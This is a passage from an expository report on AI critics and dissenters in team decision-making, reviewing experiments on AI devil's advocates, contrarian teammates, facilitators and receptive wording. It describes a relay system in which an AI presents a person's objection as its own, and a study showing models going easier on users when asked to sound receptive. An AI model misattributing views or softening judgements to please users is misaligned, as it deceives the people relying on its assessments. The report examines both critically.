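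For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people in 2023 who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. Over eight weeks of reading, forecasting and arguing, the sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the worried group 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't credit their changes to the arguments they had heard.

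Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. Of the cruxes due to resolve by 2030, they expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap. Sceptics tended to discount long theoretical arguments but said demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views.

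Nobody knows yet which group was right, so we can't say which should have changed its views, or count this as a failure to heed good criticism. But it does show that intelligent people can argue carefully for weeks, understand each other and still end up with roughly the views they started with.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar diagnosis by using a group of language models to break down what guests on a popular podcast had said about AI. On existential risk, opposing guests disagreed about what causes what and about what will happen, but seldom about current facts. About 76% of all the conclusions in the collection relied on at least one unstated premise. Finding such premises is a large part of dialectical inquiry, and an AI could do it for a team without taking either side.

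Experience elsewhere is a little more encouraging. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". No scholar thought the results fitted their opponent's view better than their own. Even so, 27 of the 29 would do it again, and they often recommended a neutral arbiter trusted by both sides. All of them came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, so the worst experiences are probably missing.

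In June 2026, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues published *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, which examined a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Language models did some of the organising by extracting each camp's claims, identifying where they conflicted and proposing experiments. The human researchers refined the designs and ran two experiments. After the camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

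Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's contribution is hard to separate from everything else, because they didn't compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration. I suspect these scientists were persuaded mostly by the data, since they could run an experiment and look at the result, while the forecasters were arguing about what would happen over the rest of the century.

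Most disputes with an AI critic are more like the one about faces. If an AI reports that a web form crashes when someone leaves a field empty, the engineer can test this in ten seconds, so it matters little whether the AI is sincere. Sincerity matters more when there is no quick test, as with a claim that a design will be hard to maintain or that customers won't want the product.

### Assigned opponent or actual assessment

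A team can introduce an AI critic as an assigned opponent or present the AI's objections as its actual assessment. If people react to AI as they do to each other, the second description should make them think harder. This gives the team a reason to want objections that reflect the AI's actual assessment, but it doesn't justify describing them that way when they don't.

Some developers prefer open labelling. Product on Purpose's *Authentic Dissent*, a set of instructions for an AI tool, tells users not to treat the model as a source of dissent, because its contrarian view is "constructed, not authentic". That advice is right when someone has asked a model to be contrarian, but it is too sweeping for an AI that reviews a code change without being told to oppose it and reports that the change will charge customers twice.

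It matters whether a critic is assigned a task or a conclusion. Nemeth's devil's advocates had to argue for a particular conclusion, whereas a building inspector has to look for hazards but can report that there are none. An AI reviewer that is free to report no problems is closer to the inspector. So are many red teams, even though Nemeth groups red teaming with other forms of pretend dissent. If a red team breaks into a system and can show how, the flaw is real whatever the team members privately believed.

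Here, an AI's "actual assessment" can mean the answer it gives when nobody has told it which side to take, whether or not it believes anything. A team can check that answer in a few ways before using the phrase.

A team using an AI as the critic should first consider the AI's instructions. "List the ten worst problems with this plan" will usually produce ten problems, even for a good plan. "Assess this plan, and say so if you find no serious problem" allows the AI to approve the plan. The team should test the second prompt on work it already knows to be sound. If the AI still reports serious faults, its objections depend more on its tendency to criticize than on the work.

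The team should also check whether the AI still supports an objection when it isn't playing the critic. It could open a fresh session, show the AI the plan and the objection, and ask whether the objection is correct without hinting at the preferred answer. If the AI now rejects the objection, the team shouldn't call either answer its considered view. A consistent answer can still be wrong, so people also need to know how often the AI's past objections of that kind turned out to be right. Without that record, calling an objection "the AI's own assessment" may make it sound authoritative and encourage people to rely on it too much.

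A team can still use an adversarial prompt to search widely for faults. It could ask the AI for the strongest case against the warehouse, have it reassess each point under neutral instructions, and pass on only the points that hold up. To describe this honestly, the team could write, "We asked the AI to look for problems. It then checked what it had found and considers these two serious." Leaving out the first sentence might make the critique more persuasive, since Nemeth's advocates lost their advantage even when everybody knew they meant what they said. But it would hide information that readers could reasonably use to judge the objections.

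An AI can also misdescribe where an objection came from. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, describes a system by Lee and colleagues that lets someone with a minority opinion share it privately with an AI, which then presents the opinion to the group as its own. This protects the person, which may matter a lot in a group with a domineering manager, but the group doesn't learn that one of its own members is worried.

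The AI could instead say that a member of the group raised the point and asked to stay anonymous. *Conviction by proxy*, from the newsletter Before the Meeting, argues that an anonymous objection differs from a staged one because somebody actually holds it. It assumes that groups become defensive because they sense insincerity, which is plausible but unproven. Anonymity may also be impossible in a very small team, where everyone can guess who the doubter is.

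Sometimes a team needs an assigned opponent. Early in planning, for example, people may want the best case for an option that nobody, including the AI, favours. The label should be just as plain: "We asked for the strongest case against this plan, whether or not the AI finds it convincing." In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that a written case for the other side may come closer to real dissent than role-play does. An AI can easily write one. The team could ask each reader to name the point they found hardest to answer, so that people don't use the case only to rehearse their existing reasons.

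## Adding an AI dissenter to a group discussion

Unlike a written critique, which people can read and put aside, an AI that joins the discussion can object while the group is still talking and answer when somebody pushes back. Researchers have tried this with working AI systems and groups of people, so the evidence doesn't have to be carried over from human teams. The experiments vary whom the AI opposes, when it speaks and what it knows. They don't compare a debate frame with a disagreement frame, so they provide only indirect evidence about framing.

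### Opposing the group or opposing another AI

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with 350 people in 120 small groups. For each of eight criminal defendants, group members read a short profile, privately predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, and then saw the prediction of a computer model named RiskComp. They discussed the case in a text chat and predicted again, and the majority view became the group's decision.

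The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on unrepresentative data, leaving out Black defendants with few earlier crimes. In the study's cases, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. Groups therefore had good reason to question RiskComp, but they would have lost some useful information by ignoring it.

Most groups also had a devil's advocate in the chat. It ran on GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, and appeared as a red skull. Participants knew it was an AI. In some groups it opposed the majority's first predictions, and in others it opposed RiskComp. It either posted three short criticisms at the start and then stopped, or took part in the conversation.

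An AI that answered every message would soon drown out three people, so the researchers gave the interactive version a three-step rule for deciding when to speak:

1. The AI classified each new message as analysis of the case, a question to the others, or neither. It stayed silent unless the message was analysis.
2. It then checked whether the analysis supported the position it was there to oppose. If not, it stayed silent.
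3. If so, it used the whole chat so far to write one or two sentences challenging that person's reasoning.

In one group, members argued that a defendant would reoffend because of his long record. The AI, which was opposing RiskComp, asked them to consider that his current charge was only a misdemeanour. One member replied that the man had 19 prior crimes and that there was "no time to rethink". If a member had argued that he would not reoffend, the AI would have said nothing.

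The rule is simple, but the AI never tests arguments for its own side, so a bad reason for doubting RiskComp goes unchallenged. The rule also doesn't limit how often the AI speaks, so three people who agree with RiskComp can trigger it repeatedly. The AI took time to work through the steps, and some replies arrived after the conversation had moved on.

Only the interactive critic of RiskComp raised accuracy significantly compared with having no devil's advocate. Groups judged different defendants, so the researchers compared each decision with other groups' decisions about the same defendant and expressed the difference in standard deviations. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269, p = 0.047). The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome is at most 0.5, so the gain was probably no more than seven percentage points, or about one extra correct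 decision for every two groups.

This result is fragile because even if none of the four versions worked, there would be a 19% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% significance threshold, assuming the comparisons were independent. Groups did somewhat better when the AI opposed RiskComp than when it opposed the majority, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). Whether the AI stayed in the conversation made no significant difference to accuracy.

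Chiang and colleagues wanted to stop groups from following RiskComp when it was wrong, but no version of the AI dissenter significantly reduced this. Groups improved mostly in judging the kinds of defendants RiskComp had been trained on, not those it judged least accurately.

If the gain is real, groups can't have achieved it just by following the critic. RiskComp was right in about 56% of cases, so an AI that always opposed it argued for the wrong answer more often than not. Groups with the interactive critic of RiskComp wrote about 198 more words than groups without a devil's advocate. From the chats, Chiang and colleagues concluded that the AI pushed people to consider more of the profile and to support their claims with evidence. Arguing with the AI may have helped groups even when it was wrong.

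The critics of the majority had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that the AI's arguments were unconvincing, or that being opposed made people less confident and less willing to talk. People may also find it easier to reconsider RiskComp's prediction than their own, since nobody in the chat has to defend RiskComp. But only 17 groups had the interactive critic of the majority, fewer than in any other condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

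### How constant objection affects a team

Groups with the interactive critic of RiskComp were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance at 4.11 out of 5, the lowest of any condition. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups without a devil's advocate. Yet participants thought the interactive versions of the AI were more collaborative and of higher quality than the versions that spoke once. The arguing seems to have lowered people's opinion of each other more than their opinion of the AI.

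They might also have reacted to the idea of an AI objecting, regardless of what it wrote. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, largely removed this possibility by not telling participants that any teammates were AI. Their 905 participants worked in teams of three, some entirely human and others with one or two AIs. A supportive AI encouraged people and looked for agreement, while a contrarian AI questioned assumptions and challenged any emerging consensus. Each team had ten minutes to rank items for surviving a winter plane crash, discuss a dilemma about a self-driving car, or invent a film plot.

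Few participants could tell AI teammates from human ones. Participants identified AI teammates as AI 31% of the time and mistook human teammates for AI 28% of the time.

The contrarian AI still made people feel less safe taking risks such as raising a problem or admitting a mistake. This psychological safety was 0.67 standard deviations lower in teams with one contrarian AI than in all-human teams, and 0.88 lower when a single person worked with two contrarian AIs. One contrarian AI also lowered discussion quality by 0.86 standard deviations, while one supportive AI raised it by 0.59 and left psychological safety unchanged. Satisfaction with the teamwork didn't change significantly in any condition.

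The drop in discussion quality is less worrying given how the raters measured quality. They did not know which teams included AIs, and they scored each chat partly on how well the team combined its ideas and moved towards a conclusion. A teammate who keeps challenging the consensus will probably lower that score even when the challenges are useful.

Participants also repeated the task alone after the discussion. On the survival task, people from teams with two humans and one contrarian AI improved more than people from all-human teams, by 0.88 standard deviations. People who worked with two supportive AIs also improved more, by 0.62 standard deviations, so the benefit may have come from the information the AIs provided about surviving in the cold rather than from their disagreement. On the other two tasks, no type of AI significantly affected individual performance.

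The contrarian AIs used more negative and moralising language than the human participants, so their framing was closer to disagreement than to an invitation to debate. Yan and colleagues tested whether nine measures of the AIs' language explained the loss of psychological safety, and found that the measures together accounted for little of it. Counting types of words is a crude way to measure tone, but the result suggests that polite wording may not make constant objection comfortable.

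### When one member already disagrees

An AI that objects can also make a discussion more pleasant for someone who would otherwise be the only dissenter. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". They told the seniors to protect the company's stability and the junior to prove their worth by making bold choices. The seniors also believed they were deciding whether the junior received a bonus.

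Each group had two 20-minute text discussions, one about whom to promote to team leader and one about which contractor to hire. The groups held one discussion without AI, and in the other, half of them had an AI that posted a counterargument after every eight messages. The AI acknowledged the others' view and then asked a question that challenged it, an approach similar to a debate frame. Lee and colleagues did not test a blunter version, so their results can't show whether this style helped.

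The other half had the same counterarguments plus the relay system from the previous section, in which the AI reworded the junior's private messages and posted them as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. Because the AI also raised objections of its own, they could not tell whether anyone in the group disagreed with them.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had proposed this design a year earlier in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, expecting it to make people with minority opinions feel safer, but in the experiment it made them feel less safe.

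| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

When the AI offered only counterarguments, juniors felt about as safe as they did without AI, but less marginalised and more satisfied. One junior said the AI's persistent arguing "made the atmosphere more fluid" and helped them see the seniors' point of view again.

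Juniors typed more with the relay, which the researchers describe as greater participation. But the juniors did not send more messages, and the increase in typing was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The evidence that the relay made juniors feel less safe is much stronger.

Interviews with the participants suggest why. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This didn't hurt juniors when the objection was the AI's own, but when the AI was relaying a junior's objection, the junior saw their own opinion dismissed and couldn't easily defend it without revealing that it was theirs. Juniors also had to follow the discussion while writing private messages, then wait for the AI's next turn before anyone saw what they had written.

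Only 12 juniors used each system, and they were playing a role among strangers, so the figures are imprecise. The tasks had no correct answer. About 80% of the final decisions matched the seniors' preferences, and Lee and colleagues say the AI's counterarguments left decisions largely unchanged. The AI made juniors feel better about the discussion, but there is little sign that it made seniors more likely to heed dissent.

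### What the AI knows

A group has more reason to listen to an AI that knows something useful. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, varied what the AI knew in an experiment with 81 student teams. The teams had to choose an airline pilot in a hidden-profile task, where members must pool what they each know. The best of the four candidates had seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad. The researchers distributed these facts so that most people would initially prefer a weaker candidate.

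Teams talked face to face for up to 30 minutes. Some could also use a laptop to consult Alex, a GPT-3.5 chatbot. In 28 teams, Alex had all the facts that the three human members had between them. In another 28, Alex replaced the third person and had only that person's share of the facts. The other 25 teams had no AI. Nobody told the teams how many of the facts Alex had.

Alex had no instructions to dissent, but when it had all the facts, it recommended the best candidate, which usually meant contradicting the team. When it had only a third of the profiles, it recommended a weaker candidate.

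Teams whose Alex had all the facts made more accurate decisions than the human teams, but teams whose Alex had partial information did not. Eight of the 28 teams with a partially informed Alex chose the best candidate, compared with seven of the 25 human teams, and in all eight at least one person had preferred that candidate from the start. When Alex had all the facts, a team's chance of choosing correctly did not depend significantly on whether anyone had initially favoured the best candidate.

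The partly informed Alex made the wrong recommendation, so people were right to doubt it. On average, they questioned its answers more than twice as often as people whose Alex had all the information. But it also had true facts that nobody else in the team had, and a team can still need such facts after rejecting an AI's recommendation. Zercher and colleagues attribute these teams' results partly to mistrust and to poor use of what Alex told them.

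The comparison is imperfect because teams with the partly informed Alex had one fewer human member. The fully informed Alex also had all the information the group had, which is rare for an AI in a real meeting. Such an AI is more likely to have read only some of the documents, so it should tell the group which ones it has read and list its facts separately from its recommendation. People can then use the facts even if they disagree with the conclusion.

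### Influence without dissent

An AI can change a group's decision without opposing anybody. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two Google DeepMind studies with 879 people in total. Groups of three had five-minute text discussions about how to divide money between charities, and their choices determined how $7,200 in real donations was split. An AI facilitator was meant to help them discuss the choice and reach agreement.

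The first study, with 204 people, compared facilitators running on three different language models. In the second, 675 people each took part in group discussions with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, with one that watched for common problems, and with no facilitator.

Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement. There was little room for improvement, since the median group in the first round already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its discussion. Participants still preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although members contributed no more equally than they did without one.

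The AI also affected where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the facilitator that watched for problems, and 3.8 points less with the one that summarised, than with no facilitator. The transcripts suggest that the AI sometimes repeated one member's unusual proposal and made it seem more official. This analysis was exploratory and covered nine charities, so another experiment might not replicate this effect. Still, a dissenting AI that begins by summarising the group's position could distort the discussion before it raises any objection.

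The facilitator that watched for problems was the most like a dissenter. It most often intervened because people were agreeing too early or without giving reasons, which it detected 636 times. Participants who preferred it mainly praised its questions, and one said they "prompted us to think deeper". People may therefore welcome requests for reasons more than repeated opposition. But Parisi and colleagues could not test whether the questions led to better decisions, because there was no correct way to divide the money.

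### Setting up an AI dissenter

Suppose a forecasting AI has recommended that the retailer build the second warehouse it is considering. The planning group could ask another AI to challenge the forecast, the managers who favour the warehouse, or both.

It is better for the AI to question the forecast first. The experiment by Chiang and colleagues modestly supports this approach, which also lets the managers change their minds without admitting that they made the original mistake. But the AI should be free to say that the forecast looks sound, unlike the critic in the experiment, which had to oppose RiskComp even when RiskComp was right.

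If the main obstacle is a powerful manager, the AI can challenge the prevailing view in its own name. By default, it shouldn't secretly pass on a junior employee's objection as its own. Lee and colleagues think a relay might still be worthwhile where people risk severe punishment for speaking openly. In that case, they suggest letting the sender edit the wording, approve it and choose when to post it, which would address some of the juniors' complaints.

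The AI should speak in response to what happens in the discussion, which is more useful than objecting after a fixed number of messages, such as eight. Lee and colleagues recommend watching for groups that converge quickly, repeat their agreement without new evidence or start making a final decision. In the warehouse discussion, the AI might notice that three people have endorsed the plan without mentioning what happens if orders fall. It could then ask, "What would the second warehouse cost us if orders stopped growing?"

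It is sensible for members to write down their own views before the AI speaks, as they did in the reoffending experiment. They are then less likely to start from the AI's first suggestion, and the group can see later whether anyone changed their mind. When the AI summarises, it should leave out numerical proposals unless it says who made them and how many people agreed.

None of these experiments tested how often a dissenter should speak, and their rates varied widely. The contrarian AIs in the study by Yan and colleagues posted about once every 50 seconds. The facilitators in the second Google DeepMind study posted a little less than once a minute, and participants' most common request about the summarising one was for fewer interruptions. The AI in the experiment with seniors and juniors posted every eight messages, probably about once every three minutes, and juniors liked it when it wasn't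 relaying their views. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that the lower rate was the reason, but about once every three minutes is a reasonable rate to start with.

The length of a dissenter's messages matters as well as their frequency. In the first Google DeepMind study, Gemini wrote an average of 539 words in each five-minute discussion, while the three people together wrote 116. A dissenter could limit itself to one objection of a sentence or two, and return to it only if somebody replies or new evidence appears. Before posting a new objection, it should compare it with its earlier ones. Lee and colleagues automated this by measuring how similar the messages were in meaning.

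In the reoffending experiment, groups gave up on the critic partly because it repeated itself. After it had made the same argument several times, one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". Participants also made fun of it when it kept asking about information that wasn't in the defendants' profiles.

Jokes like these are an obvious sign that a group has stopped listening to the AI. Less obvious signs are that people reply to each other but never to the AI, vote immediately after it objects, or thank it for an interesting point and carry on without saying whether the point is right. Satisfaction surveys won't reliably reveal any of this. People liked the facilitators that brought no significant gain in agreement, and in the reoffending experiment the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest.

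One remedy is to ask members to respond to the objection before the group decides. Lee and colleagues suggest a short reply from each member, a quick rating or a checklist. For the warehouse, one person could record whether the group accepts the objection, rejects it for a stated reason or needs to check something first. People could fill this in without thinking, but a written reason at least gives others something to question.

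If a group ignores the AI, making it more forceful is a poor response. That would add to the strain of constant objection, and the group may have good reasons for dismissing what the AI says. If members correctly answer that the warehouse lease can be cancelled at any time, they have heeded the objection even though the plan stays the same. If the AI keeps raising points that are irrelevant or that nobody can answer, the team should give it better information or take it out of the meeting.

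## Wording and labelling an AI critique

In a code review comment or a group chat, an AI critic usually has a sentence or two to explain a fault. Readers also judge from those words whether the critic is worth answering, and they may react differently if they know a program wrote the message. Researchers have tested wording and labels with working AI systems, but mostly in political or moral disagreements. These tests can show what people found pleasant or persuasive, but they rarely show whether people were right to be persuaded.

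Suppose an engineer speeds up an online checkout by removing a check for duplicate payments. An AI critic tests the new code by clicking "Pay" twice, half a second apart, and the code charges the card twice. The critic could report this in at least four ways.

| Style | Comment |
|---|---|
| Blunt assertion | "This change is wrong. Without the duplicate check, two clicks on Pay half a second apart charged the card twice. Don't merge it." |
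| Question | "Without the duplicate check, two clicks on Pay half a second apart charged the card twice. What will stop this from happening to customers?" |
| Hedged claim | "Removing the duplicate check might be a problem. Two clicks on Pay half a second apart seemed to charge the card twice, which could perhaps affect some customers." |
| Receptive wording | "I understand that you removed the duplicate check to make checkout faster, and I agree that speed matters here. Without the check, two clicks on Pay half a second apart charged the card twice. Perhaps there is a faster way to prevent that." |

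All four comments describe the same test, but "seemed to" in the hedged one makes a clear result sound doubtful, so an engineer could reasonably give it less weight.

### What makes wording receptive

The last comment in the table uses receptive language. *Conversational receptiveness* (Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, 2020) defines this as language that communicates a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. It is one way to create the perceived receptivity that Tsai and Bendersky studied, and it doesn't require speakers to give up any part of their own view.

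Yeomans and colleagues wanted to know which words make writing seem receptive, so they trained an algorithm to predict how receptive readers would find a text. They and later researchers used the data described in *receptive_train* (2025), which consist of 2,860 written responses about policy disagreements, each with an average rating from readers.

Readers' ratings are a more useful guide to wording a critique than the writer's intentions. When government executives discussed contentious policies, colleagues thought more highly of those rated as receptive by the algorithm and by their discussion partners. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict what colleagues thought of them.

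*Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* presents an updated algorithm and the weight it gives each feature of the text. Acknowledging the other person's view, as in "I understand that", and expressing agreement each have a weight of about 0.26. Hedges such as "perhaps" have a weight of only 0.04. Negations such as "don't" (−0.07) and limiting words such as "just" and "simply" (−0.05) count against the writer.

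By these weights, the hedged comment about the checkout would not seem especially receptive, despite its "might", "seemed", "could" and "perhaps", because it never mentions why the engineer removed the check. Most of the benefit comes from showing that the critic has understood the other person's reason, and the critic can do that without sounding unsure of its own view.

A guide from Northwestern University recommends acknowledgement and hedging, and suggests limiting words like "because" and "therefore". The last suggestion would be bad advice for an AI critic, since engineers need the explanation to judge whether a finding is right. Following it would also achieve little, because the updated algorithm gives such words a weight of −0.004.

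People who try to sound receptive often get it wrong. According to teaching slides from Harvard Kennedy School, people told to sound more receptive become polite and formal instead of engaging with the other view. An AI told to "be polite" may well do the same. A more precise instruction would be to state the author's reason for the change in one clause before giving the finding. The AI should take that reason from what the author wrote, because acknowledging a reason the author never had would show that it hadn't understood the change.

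In disagreements between people, receptive wording seems mainly to keep the exchange civil and make people willing to continue it. Yeomans and colleagues found that Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts were less likely to receive personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. In later experiments on political disagreements, training one person to use receptive wording also led their opponent to use it more.

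The evidence that receptive wording changes minds is weaker. When Yeomans and colleagues gave writers a short "recipe" for receptiveness, readers saw their messages as more persuasive, but this doesn't show that the readers changed their minds. Luo (2023) trained people to signal receptiveness in conversations about COVID-19 vaccines and found that they were as persuasive as people told to be as persuasive as possible. This suggests that receptive wording doesn't reduce a speaker's influence, but not that it increases it.

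### Receptive wording from an AI

Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, found much the same pattern when the speaker was an AI. In two experiments with 1,035 US adults, people wrote down their opinion on the one of four political issues on which their view was most extreme. Most then had to send at least six messages to a chatbot that argued against that opinion. They all knew it was an AI.

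One version of the chatbot was firm and avoided receptive phrases. Another acknowledged the person's views, hedged its claims and ended each message with a question or another sign of listening. A control group chatted with an AI about firefighters.

Both arguing chatbots made people's opinions less extreme by almost the same amount. Compared with the control group, the shift was 0.28 standard deviations with the firm chatbot and 0.27 with the receptive one.

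Talking to the receptive chatbot made people far more willing to talk to it again, by 1.35 standard deviations. It also made them feel warmer towards people who disagreed with them and more willing to admit that their own view might be wrong. Their own messages were more receptive too, but this didn't carry over when they later replied to another participant on a different topic.

These results suggest that an AI can seem open to persuasion, which experiments on human senders had not settled. The difference in people's willingness to talk to the AI again was linked to how far they thought it recognised its own limits and was willing to learn from others. A few phrases were enough to give that impression in one conversation, though the effect may wear off with daily use.

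A team introducing an AI critic benefits if people are more willing to use it again, even if each comment is no more persuasive, because a critic that reviews every change depends on people continuing to read its comments. But Hruschka and Appel measured this willingness immediately after a single chat. Their experiments also dealt with political opinions, which have no agreed right answers, so they can't show whether receptive wording helps people tell good criticism from bad.

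Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested the wording of more personal criticism. From an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, they chose posts whose top reply said the poster had. An AI then rewrote replies to be more receptive without changing the verdict.

The researchers showed 200 people the original and rewritten replies side by side. For human-written replies, participants rated the receptive version 1.50 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale and generally thought the person who had asked would be more likely to listen to it. The preference held among participants who thought that person was in the wrong, so it didn't just reflect a wish to see someone take that person's side.

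For replies written by AI models, the receptive version scored only 0.13 points higher. The models' original replies were already much more receptive than the human ones, which left less room for improvement. A team that uses a current model with ordinary instructions may therefore gain little by making it warmer. A team may gain more if it has told the model to be terse, or if it is passing on comments written by irritated people.

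Participants in this experiment predicted how someone else would react. The experiment did not measure whether the people receiving the criticism listened to it or changed what they did.

### Changing the tone without changing the judgement

Making an AI sound more receptive may also make it agree with people more. To measure this, Isley and colleagues described each conflict to a model twice, once from the user's point of view and once from a neutral outsider's. They scored the pair as 1 if the model blamed the user more in the neutral version, 0 if it blamed them less, and 0.5 if the blame was the same. An average of 0.5 means the point of view made no difference overall, while a higher average means the model tended to blame the user less when given the user's side.

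When the researchers asked for more receptive replies, the average rose from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. At 0.56, Claude went easier on the user more often than it went harder on them, by 12 percentage points. An AI reviewing code would be doing the same if it decided a bug was minor because the author had explained why they wanted the change.

Isley and colleagues largely avoided this by having the model write its reply first and then use a tool to reword it while staying faithful to its original judgement. Both models became much more receptive, but the averages barely changed, to 0.48 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini.

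A team could copy this method by having its AI critic record the fault, the evidence and the severity before it writes a comment. A second step would reword the comment but could not alter the record. The team should still check the reworded comment against the record, because even a careful rewrite sometimes changes the message. When Isley and colleagues told an AI to reword human replies while preserving the verdict, it preserved the verdict in 97.9% of cases. If the same rate applied to code review, about one comment in fifty would have a different conclusion after rewording.

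### Questions and hedges

Phrasing a critique as a question can make people think it through for themselves. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether the reasoning in socially divisive statements was logically valid. Some got no help, some got an AI's explanation, and others got the same content phrased as a question. The people who got questions were better at spotting flawed reasoning than those who got explanations. But the AI was always correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether questions also help people reject a mistaken critique.

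Later experiments with more conversational AI give less reason to think that asking questions helps much. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared several ways for an AI to argue against people's political views. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes one chatbot that debated participants over six turns, giving counterarguments and asking follow-up questions, and another that used a technique from therapy, asking reflective questions to help people convince themselves. Neither kind of conversation was much more persuasive than a single generic message.

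In their first experiment, Hruschka and Appel also tested a receptive chatbot that did not ask questions. They dropped it from the second because its effects hadn't differed from those of the version with questions.

The tasks may explain the difference. Danry and colleagues asked people to find a flaw in a short argument, and a well-chosen question could point them to it. A question about gun regulation doesn't lead to a correct answer in the same way. Finding a software fault is more like finding a flaw in an argument, because an engineer who asks what prevents a double charge can check the code.

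A critique phrased as a question still has to include the finding. "Have you considered customers who click twice?" omits that the AI has already produced a double charge, so a busy engineer could answer "yes" and merge the change. Such questions can also be annoying when the AI obviously knows the answer.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people looking up information were less likely to over-rely on an AI when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. Hedging can therefore help people heed an AI critique when they should, provided the hedge covers only what the AI is unsure about.

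Suppose the checkout critic has its test result but doesn't know whether the payment company would reject the second charge in real use. A better comment would be: "I understand you removed the duplicate check to make checkout faster. Without it, two clicks on Pay half a second apart charged the card twice in a test. The payment company may reject the second charge in live use, but I couldn't check that. Does anything else prevent a double charge?"

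This version combines an acknowledgement, a firm statement, a hedge and a question. No experiment has tested this exact combination, but each part gives the engineer something to use. The hedge identifies the fact that would show the finding to be harmless.

### A critic that is deliberately harsh

In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026), six experienced designers of public services advised on an AI critic. They thought constructive conflict needed some friction, so the researchers made the AI's tone adversarial rather than polite.

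They then asked 45 design students to improve a website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, 15 reviewed their work without help, 15 read step-by-step guidance about conflicts between the people affected by a design, and 15 received two rounds of four objections from the AI. Each objection came from the point of view of someone the design might affect, such as an older resident without a smartphone.

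| Averages per student | Unaided reflection | Written guidance | Adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Activity changed their design thinking (1–7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |
| Existing ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |

Students who faced the AI and students who read the guidance both reconsidered their designs more than students who reflected unaided, and by the same amount. The AI may have had further advantages. Only the AI group reported significantly more change in their design thinking than the unaided group. Five students in the AI group substantially rewrote an idea, compared with one in the guidance group and none in the unaided group. But the groups were small, and the AI and guidance groups didn't differ significantly in how many ideas they edited.

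The experiment doesn't show that a harsh tone helps, because Han and Martelaro tested only one tone. The objections were also specific to each student's design, and a polite AI making the same objections might have done as well or better. For example, one student had proposed a chatbot that would resolve every question online. After the AI objected that some older people might not use smartphones or computers, the student changed the chatbot so that it could pass people on to the city's call centre.

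Some students seem to have ignored the tone. One said, "I skipped the aggressive tone and was focusing on the information." Another felt that the AI had attacked everything and that "the previous design I made is bullshit". People may ignore rudeness from software more easily than rudeness from a colleague, but a team can't count on everyone to do so.

Students could also mark each objection as useful or not before the second round, and declare parts of their design closed to further challenge. Eleven of the 15 protected existing ideas this way. This control may have made the harshness easier to bear, but it also let people shield an idea that deserved more scrutiny. A team reviewing payment software, for example, shouldn't let an engineer block questions about double charging.

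Students' edits and self-reported reconsideration show that they heeded the AI's objections in some way, but not that their designs got better. Of the 125 tags they put on those objections, about half were "useful" and about a quarter "not useful", which suggests that they at least sorted good points from bad ones by their own standards.

### Telling people that the critic is an AI

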